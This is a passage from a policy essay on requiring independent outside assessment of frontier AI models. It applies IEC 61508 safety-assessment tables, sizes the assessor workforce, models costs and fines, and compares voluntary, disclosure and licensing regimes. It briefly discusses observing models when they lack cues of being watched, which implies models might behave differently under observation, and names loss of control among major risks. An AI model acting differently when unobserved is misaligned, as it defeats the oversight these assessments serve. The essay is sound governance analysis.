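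Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that human review of random interactions is enough, because it cannot reveal new problems before they happen. If specialists disagree about how to observe a model properly, nobody knows enough to certify that it is safe.

The objection is right about certificates, but it applies equally to self-declarations. If no test can show that Claude Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, Anthropic can't know that it is. An assessor can at least report, without any new science, that the evidence does not support the claim. Under IEC 61508, assessors can already recommend rejection when there is too little evidence.

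Many of the errors assessors catch are also fairly ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum says that rerunning a developer's tests can expose coding mistakes, biased scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. METR read Anthropic's argument about automated research carefully and found a missing stage. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Nobody knows, however, what share of serious errors assessors catch.

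Another objection is that the experts work for the developers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. Few outside groups could staff such a team. The Frontier Model Forum likewise stresses how well internal teams know their systems, and concludes that outside assessments can complement internal processes but do not replace them.

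That conclusion is compatible with requiring independent assessment. Under IEC 61508, the maker also produces most of the evidence, and the assessor judges it. Finding a gap in a safety argument takes less inside knowledge than building the model. In some fields, such as biological weapons, outsiders may know more than the developer. The Forum recognises that developers may lack the data or expertise for classified subjects.

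There may still be too few assessors. Suppose eight developers each release six models a year, and each release needs five assessors for 20 working days. That comes to 4,800 working days, or about 22 people working full-time. If each developer instead needs four investigations a year on the scale of Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, at roughly 500 working days each, the total is 16,000 days, or about 73 people. Either number seems attainable within a few years. The difficulty is finding people who understand both AI models and a field such as virology, and who don't already work for developers.

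A law that took effect next month could therefore produce long queues or a rush of unqualified firms. This is a good argument for phasing in the duty, as Illinois has done by starting its audits in 2028. It is a weaker argument for having no duty at all, because few people will train for a profession that has no guaranteed work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body to inspect them, with government approval of its standards. (Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, whose organisations could gain work from such a system.)

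### Cost, delay and false confidence

A simple calculation shows which costs matter. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, r the amount by which an assessment lowers its probability, C the price of the assessment and D the cost of the delay. The assessment is worth its cost if:

r × L > C + D

Suppose L is $100 billion, which is below Amodei's estimate for a botnet, and C is $1 million, roughly the starting price of an audit at AI Assurance Level 2. If the assessors work while the developer runs its own tests, D is close to zero, and the assessment has to lower the probability by only 1 in 100,000.

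If the assessment instead delays the release by 20 working days (28 calendar days), and the model would have earned $10 million a day, D is $280 million. The assessment must then lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 360. If assessors notice half of the dangerous errors and companies correct half of those, the release must originally have had at least a 1 in 90 chance of causing a catastrophe. Lost revenue probably overstates the cost of delay, because many customers would keep paying for the previous model. The price of an assessment hardly matters, but a long delay for every release would still be difficult to justify without evidence of serious danger.

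Companies also have to act on what assessors find. If a company corrects nothing, r is zero, however good the assessors are. The public usually can't tell whether developers have responded to outside findings, so a duty to commission an assessment needs to come with a duty to respond to it.

The most troubling drawback is false confidence. A certificate could lead a hospital to connect a model to its systems, or lead a legislature to believe it has dealt with the problem. Senior managers on the oil terminal project trusted a SIL 2 certificate in the same way. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion from an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks.

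A self-declaration can mislead people in the same way, so the comparison depends on how much more people trust a claim when an outside assessor signs it, and how much of that extra trust is justified. People would probably trust a verdict of "safe" too much. They would put less trust in a report that names the version tested, lists the questions left open and gives an expiry date. Keeping developers liable for harm would stop them from using the report to avoid responsibility.

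### The IEC 61508 tables applied to a frontier model

Functional safety offers another way to decide who should assess a claim. A declared capability level most resembles a hazard analysis, so the relevant table in IEC 61508 is the one based on the consequences of failure.

A model that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons belongs in consequence D, very many deaths. At D, only an independent organisation is sufficient. A cyberattack on a hospital might kill several people, which is consequence C. There, an independent department is enough for a familiar design, but the novelty factors can raise the requirement to an independent organisation:

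| Factor | A new frontier model |
|---|---|
| Little experience with a similar design | The developer knows the previous model but not abilities that appear for the first time |
| Greater complexity | Nobody can review the learned parameters line by line |
| Novel design | Training methods and uses change between releases, as with large groups of agents |
| Novel technology | Existing functional-safety standards do not fully cover it |
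| Few standardised features | Each developer designs its own thresholds, tests and safeguards |

All five factors point to an independent organisation. A minor update to an existing model would score lower on some of them, and an independent department might then be enough at consequence C.

The 1997 IEC draft also accepts assessment by a sufficiently separate body inside the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would hardly qualify, since executives make the final decisions in both cases. A separate division with its own budget that answered only to independent board members would probably satisfy the draft, but the experience of Boeing's representatives shows how much pressure a company can put on people who remain on its payroll.

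The SIL table is harder to apply, because developers have not set failure targets for their safeguards. If one capable attacker tried to use a model for mass murder every two years, and society would tolerate one success in 30,000 years, the safeguards would need a risk reduction factor of 15,000. That is SIL 4, which again requires assessment by an independent organisation. The attack rate and the tolerable rate are both invented, and a real assessment would first need someone with the authority to choose the tolerable rate.

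### Where the inference may fail

The tables work only if the assessor has a definite standard to assess against. IEC 61508 supplies general requirements and leaves each industry's technical committees to specify the SILs for its applications. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessments inconsistent and hard to compare. Two competent organisations could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model. They could use the developer's own framework as the standard, but then the developer would have written the criteria for its own assessment.

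A safety function also has clear limits. The valve on the pressure vessel must open at a certain pressure within a certain time, whereas a general-purpose model has no defined list of actions to perform. In his June proposal, Amodei narrows the task to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. This limits the harms an assessor must consider but not the routes to each harm. The 1997 draft also excludes precautions against unauthorised people who interfere with a safety system, but such people are among the main threats for a frontier model.

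Nobody has a failure history for frontier models. An outside assessor at a chemical plant may have seen the same kind of valve fail at fifty other sites, but no organisation has comparable experience with AI that helps design new weapons. An outside assessor of AI may therefore miss the same dangers that the developer misses.

These differences reduce what an outside assessment can prove. They weaken the case for using an outsider much less, because colleagues tend to share the designers' assumptions, and that problem gets worse when there is no standard or failure history to correct them. The analogy therefore supports independent assessment of AI models, but an assessor's approval of a model would deserve less trust than approval of a SIL 3 shutdown function.

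### Four ways to design the rules

| Design | What the law requires | Premise it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary assessment | Nothing | Works only if premise 2, lenient self-judgement, is weak |
| Required disclosure | The developer publishes its framework and results | Works only if premise 3, the need for access, is weak |
| Assessment that becomes stricter with the declared level | Closer outside scrutiny for more dangerous models | Premise 5, gain above cost |
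| Licensing | No release without approval | Premise 4, reliable assessors, in a strong form |

Voluntary assessment relies on reputation to overcome leniency. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as part of a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This works best for practices that recruits and customers can see. They can see whether a company has hired an assessor but can't easily tell how thorough the assessment was, so a less careful company can make the same safety claims for less money.

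Disclosure costs little and gives legislators evidence for later rules. Amodei supported it first for this reason. It also lets outsiders spot contradictions and changed thresholds, but it cannot reveal what a developer legitimately keeps secret or did not record.

Making independent assessment stricter at higher safety levels uses scarce assessors where a mistake would do the most harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar, voluntary approach. Outside assessors might only confirm selected parts of the developer's work for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models near or above it might also need tests that the assessors design.

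Licensing is the strictest option, and Amodei compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. Under his June proposal, a government agency or authorised private organisations would test models above a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. He wants protection against political favouritism, because an official with this power could use it to punish a company they dislike.

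A licensing authority also has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be. It may have to refuse most models near a threshold if developers must prove their models are safe, but it will approve some that nobody understands if it has to prove danger itself. IEC 61508 puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is possible because developers know what evidence will satisfy an assessor. Until AI has similar standards, it seems easier to defend giving the government a narrower power to stop a release if assessors find a specific serious danger or the developer refuses them access.

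On current evidence, the case for compulsory assessment with limited, published findings is stronger than the case for either voluntary checks or full licensing. Congress could consider such a law soon because Democrats take control of both chambers in January, although Stanton expects the White House may resist. Legislators would also have to decide which companies to cover. Several bills exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million, but startups dispute that this spares them the burden of compliance, according to Lawfare.

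### The incentive to declare a lower level

If a higher declared level brings outside assessors, delays and restrictions, developers gain by declaring a lower one. A team can do this without lying, by stopping improvements to its test tools a week early, giving the model fewer attempts, interpreting "significantly help" narrowly, or rewording the threshold. Each choice may look reasonable, but together they can place a borderline model well below the threshold.

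Penalties deter this only if they are large enough. Let K be what a developer saves by declaring the lower level, d the chance that somebody discovers the error and proves it, and F the fine. Leaving reputation aside, an honest declaration is the cheaper choice only if:

d × F > K

If declaring a lower safety level saves a developer $20 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. A developer that made an honest mistake in its own favor might face no penalty.

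Stricter duties could also discourage precaution. Anthropic treats models as CB-1 without firm evidence that they reach the threshold, which is a relatively light burden under its own policy. If treating a model as CB-1 triggered months of compulsory assessment, the company would have a reason to wait for proof.

SILs create less incentive to understate danger. The plant's hazard analysis determines which SIL a function needs, and a valve maker usually wants to claim a higher capability because it helps sales. An AI developer both estimates the danger and pays for the precautions, so it has a commercial incentive to keep its estimate low.

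One remedy is to trigger assessment with a criterion that the developer cannot easily interpret in its own favour. Amodei's June proposal uses computing power, which is less ambiguous than "significantly help". But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a small model trained on specialised biological data might escape assessment.

A better arrangement would use computing power only to decide which models get a first outside check, and would also require one for specialised models in dangerous fields. The assessor would check the declared level before anyone relied on it to reduce scrutiny. Regulators could also order full assessments of some low-rated models at random. Developers would then have less to gain from declaring a low level, much as back-checks in Gujarat deterred false pollution readings.
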